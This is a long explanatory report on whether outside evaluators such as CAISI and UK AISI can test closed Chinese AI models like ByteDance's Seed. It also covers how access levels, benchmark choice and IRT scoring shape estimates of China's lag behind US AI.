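# Can outside evaluators assess closed Chinese AI models, and what does limited access do to capability estimates?

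## Which Chinese models outside evaluators can and cannot test

Estimates of how far Chinese AI lags behind American AI rest largely on tests by outside evaluators, who measure what a model can do without having built it. Some work for governments, at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) or the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and others for universities, non-profit groups or companies that publish rankings. They mostly test large language models, which answer questions, write code and operate other software. A developer trains such a model by setting its weights, the billions of numbers that make it up. Anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model, because its developer has published the weights. The developer of a closed model keeps them private, so everyone else has to use the developer's app or an API, which lets programs send questions to the hosted model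 and receive answers.

Leading Chinese developers publish weights far more often than leading American ones do, and the published models (DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and GLM) are the ones people outside China know. Inside China, everyone seems to use Doubao, a chatbot from ByteDance, the company that created TikTok. The main models behind Doubao, which ByteDance calls Seed, are closed. People abroad report that their app stores do not offer Doubao, and most journalism about it is in Chinese. So it is reasonable to ask whether any Western evaluator has had access to the best Chinese models. If none has, a claim like "China is seven months behind" applies only to the Chinese models that are easy to download.

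Foreigners can buy access to several Seed models, including Seed 2.0 Pro, ByteDance's flagship in the spring of 2026. But when an outside software project checked ByteDance's overseas platform around the start of August, it did not find Seed 2.1 Pro, the successor that customers in China had been using since June.

### How a score becomes a lag

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, such as 500 programming problems, each with automatic checks that the code must pass. The score is the share of problems solved. Because the tasks stay the same, evaluators can compare a model from this month with one from last year.

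A Chinese model's lag on a benchmark is how much earlier the first American model with an equal or higher score came out. In a made-up example, a Chinese model released in June solves 60% of the problems, and the first American model to solve at least 60% came out the previous November. China is then seven months behind on that benchmark.

Errors in a model's score lead to errors in its estimated lag. If the best American scores were rising by two points a month around that time, a tester who set up the Chinese model poorly and got 54% would overestimate the lag, putting it at about ten months. An inflated score would make the lag look shorter than it is.

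China's lag is the lag of its best model, so leaving that model out can lengthen the estimate or leave it unchanged, but can't shorten it, provided the other scores are right. Leaving out an unreleased American model causes the opposite error, making China look closer than it is. How much a missing Chinese model lengthens the estimate depends on how good the model was, which nobody has measured.

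It is hard to measure a model's capabilities with one benchmark, even when everyone can test the model. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief on Chinese open-weight models, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) warn that benchmarks often fail to measure what their makers claim, and that comparisons often rely on developers' own figures. They cite CAISI's finding that many leading models perform differently in independent tests than in their developers' reports. They consider indices that pool many tests more useful, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), for which the research group Epoch AI combined 39 benchmarks into one score per model at the time of their brief. Pooling evens out the quirks of single tests, but it doesn't help with a model that no one could test.

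### Degrees of access

Meinhardt and colleagues treat openness as a gradient, from models that only the developer can use to models that anyone can download. For an evaluator outside China, the gradient has roughly five steps.

Downloadable weights give a tester the most access. The tester runs the model on their own machines and can keep one version fixed for years, repeat a test, change the settings, train the model further to see what it can do with practice, and examine its internal workings. Test questions stay secret because they never leave the tester's machines, and the developer need not know that a test took place. But the largest models need racks of expensive chips, and the tester needs the expertise to configure the model properly, since a bad configuration distorts the results.

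The next level of access down is an official API that accepts foreign customers. Evaluators can still use a program to put thousands of questions to the model overnight, which is all that most benchmarks require. But the questions go to the developer's servers, and the developer decides which version answers and how long it stays available. One example is BytePlus, ByteDance's cloud for customers outside China. TanStack's *BytePlus*, the documentation of an independent software toolkit, warns that the platform "retires model ids aggressively" and that its published lists include models that no longer respond. An evaluator who tries to repeat a test months later may find that the model has been withdrawn.

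The next group of services works in much the same way but requires registration in China because of Chinese law. SiliconFlow, a Chinese company that hosts models from many developers, cites the country's Cybersecurity Law, which obliges network operators to ask users for their real identity and to refuse service to those who withhold it. Unverified customers cannot add money to a SiliconFlow account. The large cloud companies apply the rule according to where the server is. Alibaba Cloud requires customers of its international site to complete real-name registration when they buy services in the Chinese mainland. Tencent Cloud's *Identity Verification Overview* sets the same condition, with Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan exempt. This requirement therefore applies to a foreign customer who buys from a data centre in Beijing, but not to one who buys from a data centre in Singapore.

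This barrier limits who can test but has little effect on what a test can show. A researcher at a Chinese university who has passed the check can run the same automated benchmark that a foreigner would run on an overseas API. A body like CAISI, however, would presumably have to identify itself to the developer before testing, and the developer could in principle treat its account differently. An app is worse for testing than an API because the tester has to type questions in by hand, the app may add its own instructions and tools, and the company can replace the underlying model without telling anyone.

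A preview on a public voting site gives evaluators even less control, although anyone can take part. Visitors ask a question and vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models, and the site turns the votes into ratings. ByteDance entered a preview of Seed 2.1 on one such site, Code Arena, before the launch. Because visitors can't choose which models answer, an evaluator can't use the vote to run a fixed set of questions on one model. The preview may also differ from the model later sold.

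Outsiders can't test internal models at all. They have only what the developer chooses to publish and what employees tell journalists.

### Where the main developers stand

| Developer | Model family | How a tester abroad can reach its models |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | Download; also DeepSeek's own API |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi | Download |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | GLM | Download |
| Alibaba | Qwen | Download for much of the family; hosted access for the closed models at the top |
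| Baidu | Ernie | Download for Ernie 4.5 (June 2025); its best model of late 2025 was closed |
| Tencent | Hunyuan | Download for some models; hosted access for others |
| ByteDance | Seed | Overseas API for Seed 2.0 Pro and 2.1 Turbo; Seed 2.1 Pro on the Chinese platform only (as of early August 2026) |

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai models are easy for outsiders to test because the companies publish the weights of their main models. They continued to do so in summer 2026, with releases including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Other companies can also host the models. TanStack lists DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on ByteDance's BytePlus, alongside ByteDance's own Seed. A tester without the hardware can therefore rent access to the same weights from a company other than the developer, and can compare two hosts if a result looks odd. DeepSeek also sells access directly, and its English-language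 *Open Platform Terms of Service* let customers build its chat models into their own products.

Alibaba has released Qwen models in many sizes for download, and they are among the most downloaded in the world, but it offers the largest, the Max line, only through its own cloud. These closed models matter more for estimating how far Chinese models lag than all the small open ones together. Foreign testers can still use a closed Qwen model if Alibaba sells it from outside mainland China, because of how the company applies the registration rule.

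Baidu's move to open weights was only partial. Its chief executive had been one of the loudest defenders of closed models in China, and Meinhardt and colleagues describe the publication of Ernie 4.5 in June 2025 as a U-turn. But the same brief reports that in December 2025, Baidu's best model was in a statistical tie with the leading American models on the voting site Chatbot Arena, while none of the site's 25 highest-rated open-weight models came from Baidu. Its best model must therefore have been closed. When a company publishes some weights but holds back its best model, an evaluator who tests only the downloadable models will rate the company too low.

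Tencent is in the same mixed group. Meinhardt and colleagues count it among the large Chinese companies that release open models, and it requires identity documents only for the mainland version of its cloud service.

### Seed, Doubao and Dola

ByteDance uses several names for closely related things, so it is easy to test one and report on another. Seed is the family of models, and Doubao is the chatbot that runs on them in China. Dola is the chatbot for users abroad, and people outside China who try to open Doubao's website report that they land on Dola. ByteDance offers programmers two cloud platforms, Volcano Engine in China and BytePlus elsewhere.

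ByteDance has given outsiders little evidence of whether Dola runs the same model as Doubao. When it launched Seed 2.1 on 23 June 2026, it opened the models to users of Doubao and Volcano Engine and did not mention Dola (*Seed2.1 Officially Released*, 2026). It had released Seed 2.0 Pro through the same two Chinese channels, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance's Seed2.0 adds even more price pressure on Western AI models*. Volcano Engine and BytePlus probably sell the same build of Seed 2.1 Turbo, because their names for it share a date code and differ only in the brand: "doubao-seed-2-1-turbo-260628" on Volcano Engine, according to LLM Reference, an independent catalogue of models, and "dola-seed-2-1-turbo-260628" on BytePlus, according to TanStack's list. But the Dola app could run this build with different filters, or a cheaper model. Someone typing questions into the app can't easily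 tell, so evaluators should not report a test of Dola as a test of Doubao.

ByteDance's Volcano Engine asks customers to verify their identity. Two guides by outside software projects treat this as compulsory. pyVideoTrans' *Volcano Ark Translation Channel* mentions a face or bank-card check, and Tavo's *Doubao API Key Acquisition* (2026) mentions identity documents or company credentials. It is less clear how ByteDance handles foreign passports or foreign companies.

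BytePlus is the more natural route for a foreigner. Opper, a reseller of model access, reports in *BytePlus* that the platform's servers are in Malaysia and that some Seed models are also available from Ireland. TanStack is the best guide to what the platform sells, because its programmers list only models that answered a live request. Around the start of August 2026, they listed eighteen chat models, twelve of them from the Seed family. The list included Seed 2.0 Pro and Seed 2.1 Turbo, the cheaper and faster of the two new models, but not Seed 2.1 Pro. Both 2.1 models had gone on sale in China on the day of the launch, 杨 (2026) reported in *字节豆包Seed2.1 正式发布* for the Chinese news site DoNews.

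Seed 2.1 Pro's absence may have been only a delay. Seed 2.0 Pro on BytePlus is dated 28 March 2026, which Puter, another reseller, also gives as its release date. ByteDance had scored a version labelled 0215, apparently for 15 February, six weeks earlier. Six weeks after the launch of Seed 2.1 is 4 August, so a list from the first days of August is too early to show whether the model was late or withheld. BytePlus also requires each account to activate some models. TanStack's programmers found that a new video model, Seedance 2.5, was on the platform but unavailable to accounts that had not activated it, and Seed 2.1 Pro could have been restricted in a similar way. LLM Reference's *Seed 2.1 Pro* lists Volcano Engine as the only seller, but the entry dates from three days after the launch, so it adds little evidence.

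ByteDance sometimes withholds a model from particular countries. It began selling an earlier video model, Seedance 2.0, in more than 100 countries but not in the United States, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance rolls out Seedance 2.0 to 100 countries*. This followed legal disputes with Hollywood studios over copyrighted characters and film stars. Chat models raise that problem less, so the episode is weak evidence about whether ByteDance would withhold Seed models. Still, a model available on BytePlus may not be available to an American evaluator.

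The dates also matter because two builds with the same name can differ a good deal. ByteDance's *Seed2.0* gives scores for two versions of the smaller Seed 2.0 Lite, from February and late April. Between them, the score on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, fell from 72.1% to 64.0%, while the score on a set of medical questions with images rose from 64.0 to 79.6. If a foreign evaluator tests the March build of Seed 2.0 Pro through BytePlus and gets a lower score than ByteDance published for the February build, ByteDance may have exaggerated, the evaluator may have set the test up badly, or the two builds may differ. The evaluator can't tell which without access to the February build. Inworld's *ByteDance/Seed 2.0 PRO* offers the model through a separate host, DeepInfra, which gives more people access, but customers of a resold API still can't choose a build that the seller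 doesn't carry.

ByteDance has published some weights too. It released Seed-OSS-36B under a permissive licence in August 2025, according to NVIDIA's *bytedance / seed-oss-36b-instruct*. Testers can do anything with it that downloadable weights allow. But it is fairly small and ten months older than Seed 2.1, so testers can learn little from it about what Doubao's users get.

No outside evaluator, Chinese or foreign, can test the models that ByteDance has not released to anyone. At the end of August 2026, the Chinese outlet 白鲸实验室 reported in 钛媒体's *独家｜字节豆包2.2推迟发布，Coding疯狂补课* that the next version, Doubao 2.2, would miss its planned August release. According to IT之家's *消息称字节跳动豆包大模型2.2将推迟发布，原计划8月推出* (2026), which relayed the story, ByteDance wanted more training time to improve the model's coding and tool use, and the Seed team was also working on a much larger next-generation model.

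The same reporting suggests that none of them is far ahead of everything outsiders have measured, at least in coding. According to IT之家, the Seed team wanted its coding to make the sort of impact by the end of 2026 that GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, two open-weight models that anyone can test, had already made. A company with a large secret lead in coding would have little reason to set itself that target. ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, also told staff on 6 August that the company would accept being behind in language models for a while and keep building its own. Still, the account of the team's aims comes from the press, and coding is only one skill. A hidden lead is harder to dismiss in video and image understanding, where ByteDance claims some of its best results.

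## Tests on weights the evaluator has downloaded

DeepSeek published the weights of its V4 Pro model in April 2026. CAISI ran the model on its own cloud servers and reported on 1 May that it was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's figures showed a gap of about two months. Because CAISI had the weights, it could rule out the most obvious explanation for the discrepancy, that one side had run the model badly. Most of the discrepancy seems to come from the choice of tests.

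### How CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI (2026) used the settings that DeepSeek recommends, including the one that lets the model reason longest before answering. Small details like these affect scores. When CAISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 that summer, its mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt from Z.ai that mostly tells the model how to format its answer.

To check its setup for mistakes, CAISI repeated one of DeepSeek's own tests, GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions written by PhD-level experts. CAISI got 90%. *DeepSeek V4*, a third party's copy of DeepSeek's reported results, lists 90.1%.

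CAISI then compared V4 with American models on nine benchmarks in five domains.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber: 285 difficult hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% (estimated from part of the test) |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software: fixing reported faults in real programs | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
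| PortBench | Software: rewriting a tool in another programming language | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| FrontierScience | Science: olympiad and research-style problems | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science: expert multiple-choice questions | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | Abstract reasoning: puzzles that people solve without training | 79% | 63% | no score | 46% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics competition | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
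| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics competition | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics competition | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| Overall score | All five domains | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

Two of these tests are not public. CAISI built PortBench and keeps the tasks secret. The ARC-AGI-2 tasks come from the ARC Prize Foundation, which calls the set "semi-private" because a few outside companies may have seen the tasks while hosting models for testing. Developers can't easily train a model on questions they have never seen, so contamination is much less of a worry on these two tests than on the other seven. CAISI also says it chose its benchmarks in advance, which would have stopped it from picking tests on which V4 did badly.

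### From right answers to months

CAISI couldn't simply average the scores, because the tests differ in difficulty and not every model took all of them. It used a method inspired by Item Response Theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for exams. IRT estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is from the same table of right and wrong answers. Here the students are AI models. The formula is

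p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

In this formula, θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and p is the probability that the model solves the task. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. This is the one-parameter version of IRT, in which tasks differ only in difficulty, so it doesn't account for weak models guessing some answers correctly. CAISI fitted the abilities and difficulties to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, including some older benchmarks that V4 was not tested on.

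CAISI reports ability on a scale where an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 scored 800, so the 460-point gap makes GPT-5.5's odds 10^(460/400), or about 14, times as high. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. On a task that V4 solves one time in ten, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 61% of the time.

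The scores in the table look closer than that. On PortBench, 78% against 44% is only a 4.5-fold difference in odds. This can happen because an average mixes easy tasks with hard ones. Suppose V4 solves 90% of the easy half of a benchmark and 2% of the hard half, averaging 46%. With 14 times the odds on every task, GPT-5.5 would solve about 99% and 22%, averaging 61%. The odds calculated from those averages differ by less than a factor of two.

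To convert points to months, CAISI fitted one trend line to the American models that had set a new national record and another to the Chinese ones. The American line is about eight months ahead. V4 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

The statistical uncertainty in V4's score hardly affects this estimate. If GPT-5 would also score about 800, the American frontier rose by 460 points in eight months, or nearly 60 points a month. CAISI's margin of error for V4 is 28 points either way, which is about two weeks of progress at that rate.

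The choice and weighting of the tests matter much more. CAISI weighted the five domains equally. CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2 are each the only test of their domain in the table, so each counts for a fifth of V4's result, and PortBench counts for a tenth. The three tests where V4 was furthest behind GPT-5.5 therefore carry half the weight.

In *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, a newsletter on open-weight models, Brand and Lambert (2026) attribute the size of the gap to these three tests. They object that CAISI ran V4 on only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond and used IRT to estimate the rest, that outsiders can't see PortBench, and that CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard. The partial run seems the most serious problem, because it affects only V4 in the table and because so much depends on it. The ARC-AGI-2 scoring is less troubling, since CAISI averaged the results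 the same way for every model.

Brand and Lambert also think CAISI's setup was too simple. In the coding tests, a model could run commands in a loop until it had used up a fixed budget of text. Programmers, however, use models inside products such as Claude Code, and developers train their models for such products. As an example of what simple setups miss, they cite the conversion of Bun, a software tool, from one programming language to another, which involved a million lines of changes. It is unclear which country's models a better setup would help more. They say in the newsletter that Brand thinks the gap between the best open-weight models and the closed ones is smaller than Lambert does. They also point out that the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which also uses IRT, has shown a gap of roughly three to seven months since DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025.

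### Why DeepSeek's figures were more flattering

According to DeepSeek's data, V4 was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI's data showed it to be about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old, so the two estimates for the same weights differ by about six months.

CAISI and DeepSeek agree almost exactly on GPQA-Diamond, which CAISI repeated as a check. They disagree mainly about which tests to count. DeepSeek's report featured benchmarks on which V4 was roughly level with the American models, and CAISI found larger gaps on tests that the report left out, especially the three that Brand and Lambert discuss.

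DeepSeek could not have run PortBench, because CAISI doesn't publish the tasks, and it could not have run the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 tasks on its own. It would therefore be unfair to conclude that DeepSeek hid its bad results. The tests it could run are often too easy to separate the leading models. Even GPT-5.4 mini, a small and cheap model, scored at least 90% on the three mathematics competitions in CAISI's table. A developer that honestly reports its results on tests like these will still make its model look close to the frontier.

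### GLM-5.2 and the British cyber tests

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI published *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) in July. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and did not test through Z.ai, DeepSeek or any other company that hosts their models. It warned that tests through those services might give different results, especially on security and on whether a model refuses harmful requests. A host can add its own filters, for example. CAISI's results apply to the weights and may not describe what Z.ai's customers get.

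CAISI tried to match Z.ai's service in one respect. It ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2, which needs less memory, because Z.ai appeared to be serving that version to its users. It then reproduced Z.ai's scores on GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2026, a mathematics test, to check that compression had not made the model much worse.

Overall, CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months before it. The gap for V4 was eight months, but it isn't clear how much of the apparent two-month gain is real. Between the two evaluations, CAISI dropped ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 had one of its worst results, and added ExploitBench, in which models build attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine. GLM-5.2 also did no better than V4 on PortBench, scoring 42% against 44%.

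Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench, CAISI measured it as significantly lower than that of the older Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 also fell short of the claim on a public test, SWE-Bench Verified, where it scored 75% and Opus 4.8 scored 87%. Z.ai had published no cyber scores. CAISI found GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

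UK AISI reached the same conclusion about GLM-5.2 using different tasks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, also from July 2026, estimates that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro perform like closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

The estimate comes from two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, from problems a data analyst might manage to problems for specialists with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best models from four months earlier, at every level. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older than V4.

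The other kind of test was a simulated network that the model had to break into without help. In the one AISI describes most fully, "The Last Ones", a complete attack takes 32 steps across about 20 computers, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older than V4 and had not been at the cyber frontier even at release. The range of four to seven months therefore fits GLM-5.2 well but understates how far V4 Pro lags on long attacks. AISI gives the simulated networks less weight because it has fewer of them. When a model stalls, it is also hard to tell whether it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan.

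Neither institute did everything that downloaded weights allow. An attacker with the weights could train GLM-5.2 further on hacking or remove its refusals. CAISI did not test versions with refusals removed. AISI did not tune its setup to get the most out of each model, and says it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly as a result. AISI's finding also covers only cyber skills.

Cost can also be a barrier. Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla describes a setup for running it that uses at least 64 specialised chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Government institutes can afford this, but most university groups probably can't.

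### Can anyone check the private tests?

After CAISI published its results for V4, ollin, a commenter on the technology forum Hacker News, offered two explanations for the gap on private tests. The commenter favored the explanation that DeepSeek had tuned V4 for public benchmarks and that the model was less capable on unfamiliar tasks. A less charitable explanation was that American models do best "on benchmarks that only the US government can run". The commenter added that even an impartial evaluator can overlook setup errors more often for some models than for others, and that a Chinese government body might have reached the opposite result.

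Suspicion of CAISI's motives is understandable. It is part of the US Department of Commerce, and President Trump's AI Action Plan instructs it to evaluate "U.S. and adversary AI systems". In September 2025 it tested three earlier DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) against four American ones. The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, announced the results in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which quotes the Secretary of Commerce as saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says CAISI probably has a political agenda, and contrasts CAISI's picture of a widening gap in 2026 with an index from the company Artificial Analysis, on which the gap had stayed about the same.

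Still, the US government controls access to only one of the nine tests, PortBench, which has a tenth of the weight. The commenter counted CTF-Archive-Diamond as private, but CAISI describes CTF-Archive as a public benchmark. ARC-AGI-2 belongs to a foundation outside the government. V4 was also well behind GPT-5.5 on the other two tests that account for most of the gap. Anyone with the hardware can download V4 and run the public tests, including the part of CTF-Archive-Diamond that CAISI skipped. UK AISI's agreement with CAISI about GLM-5.2's cyber skills is also reassuring, although the two institutes are partners and probably share some blind spots.

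For now, readers have to take the PortBench result on trust. CAISI said in May that it would publish a detailed description, which would let outsiders judge whether the tasks are sensible. Publishing the tasks would end their use as a private test, but CAISI could let another institute run them in confidence. CAISI ran DeepSeek's model on its own servers but queried the American models through cloud APIs, which sent the tasks to outside companies' machines. CAISI presumably has agreements about what those companies may keep, but if any tasks leaked into training data, American models would be more likely to benefit.

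CAISI's table gives little support to the idea that V4 was specially tuned for public tests. V4 scored 74% on the public SWE-Bench Verified and 44% on the private PortBench, but GPT-5.4 mini's scores were similar, at 73% and 41%. Unless OpenAI tuned its small model in the same way, the simpler explanation is that PortBench is harder and better separates strong models from middling ones. In that case, V4's poor PortBench result is evidence of a real gap in ability, whatever was in its training data.

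### Which Chinese models CAISI compared

In December 2025, CAISI wrote that Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot had released on 6 November, was the most capable model from any China-based developer at the time of its release. This was CAISI's broadest claim about a Chinese model, and to support it, CAISI would have had to compare Kimi K2 Thinking with the best models from ByteDance, Alibaba and Baidu, including closed ones.

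The published results include no closed Chinese model. Besides Kimi K2 Thinking, the table of capability scores includes three Chinese models, DeepSeek's V3.1, R1-0528 and R1, all open-weight. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B, also open-weight, appears only in a separate chart on censorship. So the evidence shows only that Kimi K2 Thinking was better than those three DeepSeek models.

The claim could easily be wrong, because Kimi's lead over DeepSeek V3.1 was small on most tests. The two tied at 40% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and Kimi led 56% to 55% on SWE-Bench Verified and 84% to 79% on science questions. CAISI called Kimi only a modest improvement. A closed model would have needed to be only a little better than V3.1 to overtake Kimi, and Baidu's closed flagship was level with the leading American models in public votes that month. Votes and benchmarks measure different things, so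 this doesn't prove that Baidu was ahead, but CAISI published nothing that would rule it out.

In one place, CAISI described V4 more carefully, as the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. Its table of results for V4 leaves out even some open-weight rivals. The table has no Kimi model, although in April 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Kimi K2.6 54 points on its index and V4 Pro 52. Testers can fill that gap at any time by downloading Kimi K2.6.

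### What changes when the weights are not available

CAISI has to test American closed models without their weights, with help from the developers. For the capability tests in its GLM-5.2 assessment, it used versions of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview that the public can't get. These had the outer layer of safety filters switched off so that refusals would not lower the scores. CAISI is the US industry's main government contact for this kind of testing. ByteDance would have to give CAISI similar access to Seed, and neither side has an obvious reason to want that arrangement.

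Without such an arrangement, CAISI would lose most of the controls it had with V4. It could send ByteDance the recommended settings but could not confirm that the servers applied them, or find out whether ByteDance had compressed the model. It could still try to reproduce one of ByteDance's scores, but if the results differed, it could not look for the cause on its own machines. It also could not keep a copy for next year's tests, which matters for a trend line that compares models over several years.

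Testing a model through its provider's API can expose private test tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation says it sends its semi-private tasks to outside APIs only if the provider agrees to retain no data, and it acknowledges that sending them still carries some risk. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, describes another set that the foundation keeps fully private. ByteDance could sign the same agreement as other providers, but the foundation would have to decide whether to trust it to comply. CAISI would face the same choice with PortBench.

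A developer can also remove this obstacle by publishing the weights. AISI said in July that it would test Kimi K3 on the same basis as GLM-5.2 once Moonshot published them. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) predates the release of the weights.

The IRT calculation doesn't require the weights. If CAISI ran its public benchmarks on Seed 2.0 Pro through BytePlus, it could score the answers on the same scale as V4's. However, the result would describe whichever build ByteDance was serving that week, and ByteDance could have seen the questions in advance.

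## Tests through a service the developer controls

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 but did not publish the weights until 27 July. Until then, outsiders could use K3 only through a hosted service, as with a closed model. UK AISI and CAISI tested it and reported their results on 23 July.

Their report comes closest to an experiment on how access affects an evaluation. CAISI had also reported on DeepSeek V4 Pro a week after its release, so the two evaluations were about equally fast. CAISI had V4's weights and ran nine benchmarks in five domains, while the two institutes didn't have K3's weights and reported only two tests, both of hacking skills. They may have put cyber first because it was the most urgent, but they also wrote that they ran a selective set of cyber tests "due to the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup".

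They did not explain what was wrong with the hosting. They may not have wanted to send secret tasks to Moonshot, but that can't be the whole explanation, because they ran "The Last Ones", the simulated company network, which is presumably private. They describe their tests as a mix of public and private ones, and ExploitBench is public.

Moonshot may have had too little capacity. Before the weights came out, the blogger thezvi wrote in *On Kimi K3* that access was spotty and few people had been able to try the model. Ten attempts at The Last Ones can use up to a billion tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. At K3's launch prices of $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written (The Decoder, *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5*), that would cost at most $15,000. A government institute can afford this, but an overloaded service may not be able to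 deliver a billion tokens in a week.

### What two tests could establish

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24% on the 41 hacking tasks of ExploitBench, while the leading American models averaged 76%. In the simulated network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven.

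So K3 was clearly well behind the best American models at hacking, and it was probably ahead of GLM-5.2, since it led on both tests. Turning these results into a lag in months is much harder. The institutes used the same kind of IRT calculation as for V4, but K3's overall cyber score is based on ExploitBench alone. They warn that this score has a larger margin of error than those of the other models, which took more tests.

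As a rough estimate, if each of the 41 tasks were a simple pass or fail, a score of 32% would have a margin of about 14 percentage points either way. On CAISI's scale, where 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten, that is about 120 points either way, compared with 28 for V4's overall score. If the cyber frontier was rising at the rate CAISI's overall scores suggest, nearly 60 points a month, K3's lag would be uncertain by two months either way, compared with two weeks for V4. The real margin for K3 is probably somewhat smaller, because ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress.

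The choice of domain matters even more. While the institutes were testing K3's hacking, Artificial Analysis tested its general abilities, also before the weights were out, and K3 looked much stronger. It scored 57 on the company's index, and The Decoder lists 60 for Claude Fable 5, 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 56 for Claude Opus 4.8. K3 therefore looked just behind the American frontier on the index but far behind it on the cyber tests.

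Both could be right. Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one, in this case Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder points out that Anthropic blocks requests for advanced hacking help, so a model trained on Fable's answers would learn little about hacking. This is only a hypothesis about how Moonshot trained K3. Whatever the cause, an evaluator whose access allows tests in only one domain can easily misjudge the model's abilities in others.

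### After the weights came out

Moonshot published K3's weights as promised, along with a technical report and some of its own software for running the model, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. AISI could then run the cyber tests it had planned for the weights.

A fuller assessment does not seem to have followed. UK AISI and CAISI updated their page on 12 August, more than two weeks after the weights came out, but they still call the assessment preliminary, and K3's overall cyber score is still based on ExploitBench alone. By comparison, CAISI published a 21-page assessment of GLM-5.2, covering its general capabilities, safeguards and security, about three weeks after that model's release. Anzen Research, a little-known group, audited K3 after the weights came out, but it looked at other things, such as persuasion and misaligned behaviour,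 and for capabilities it quotes the institutes' July figures.

Moonshot repeated the sequence in October. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that Moonshot announced the new model on a Friday and planned to publish the weights a week and a half later, on 4 November. Artificial Analysis had already tested it and placed it above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its index. People therefore form their first impression of a leading Chinese model from hosted tests, even when the release of its weights will soon make it one of the easiest models to test.

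Outside evaluators may not have time to test every model they can access. METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its capacity is limited and that it may skip some releases entirely. A Chinese model may therefore be missing from a chart like METR's for reasons unrelated to its developer.

### Private questions on the developer's server

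A developer that runs its own model can log the questions an evaluator sends, and the log can end up in training data, either on purpose or because nobody filtered it out. The evaluator doesn't send the answers, but the developer can pay experts to solve the questions. Its next model would then score too high.

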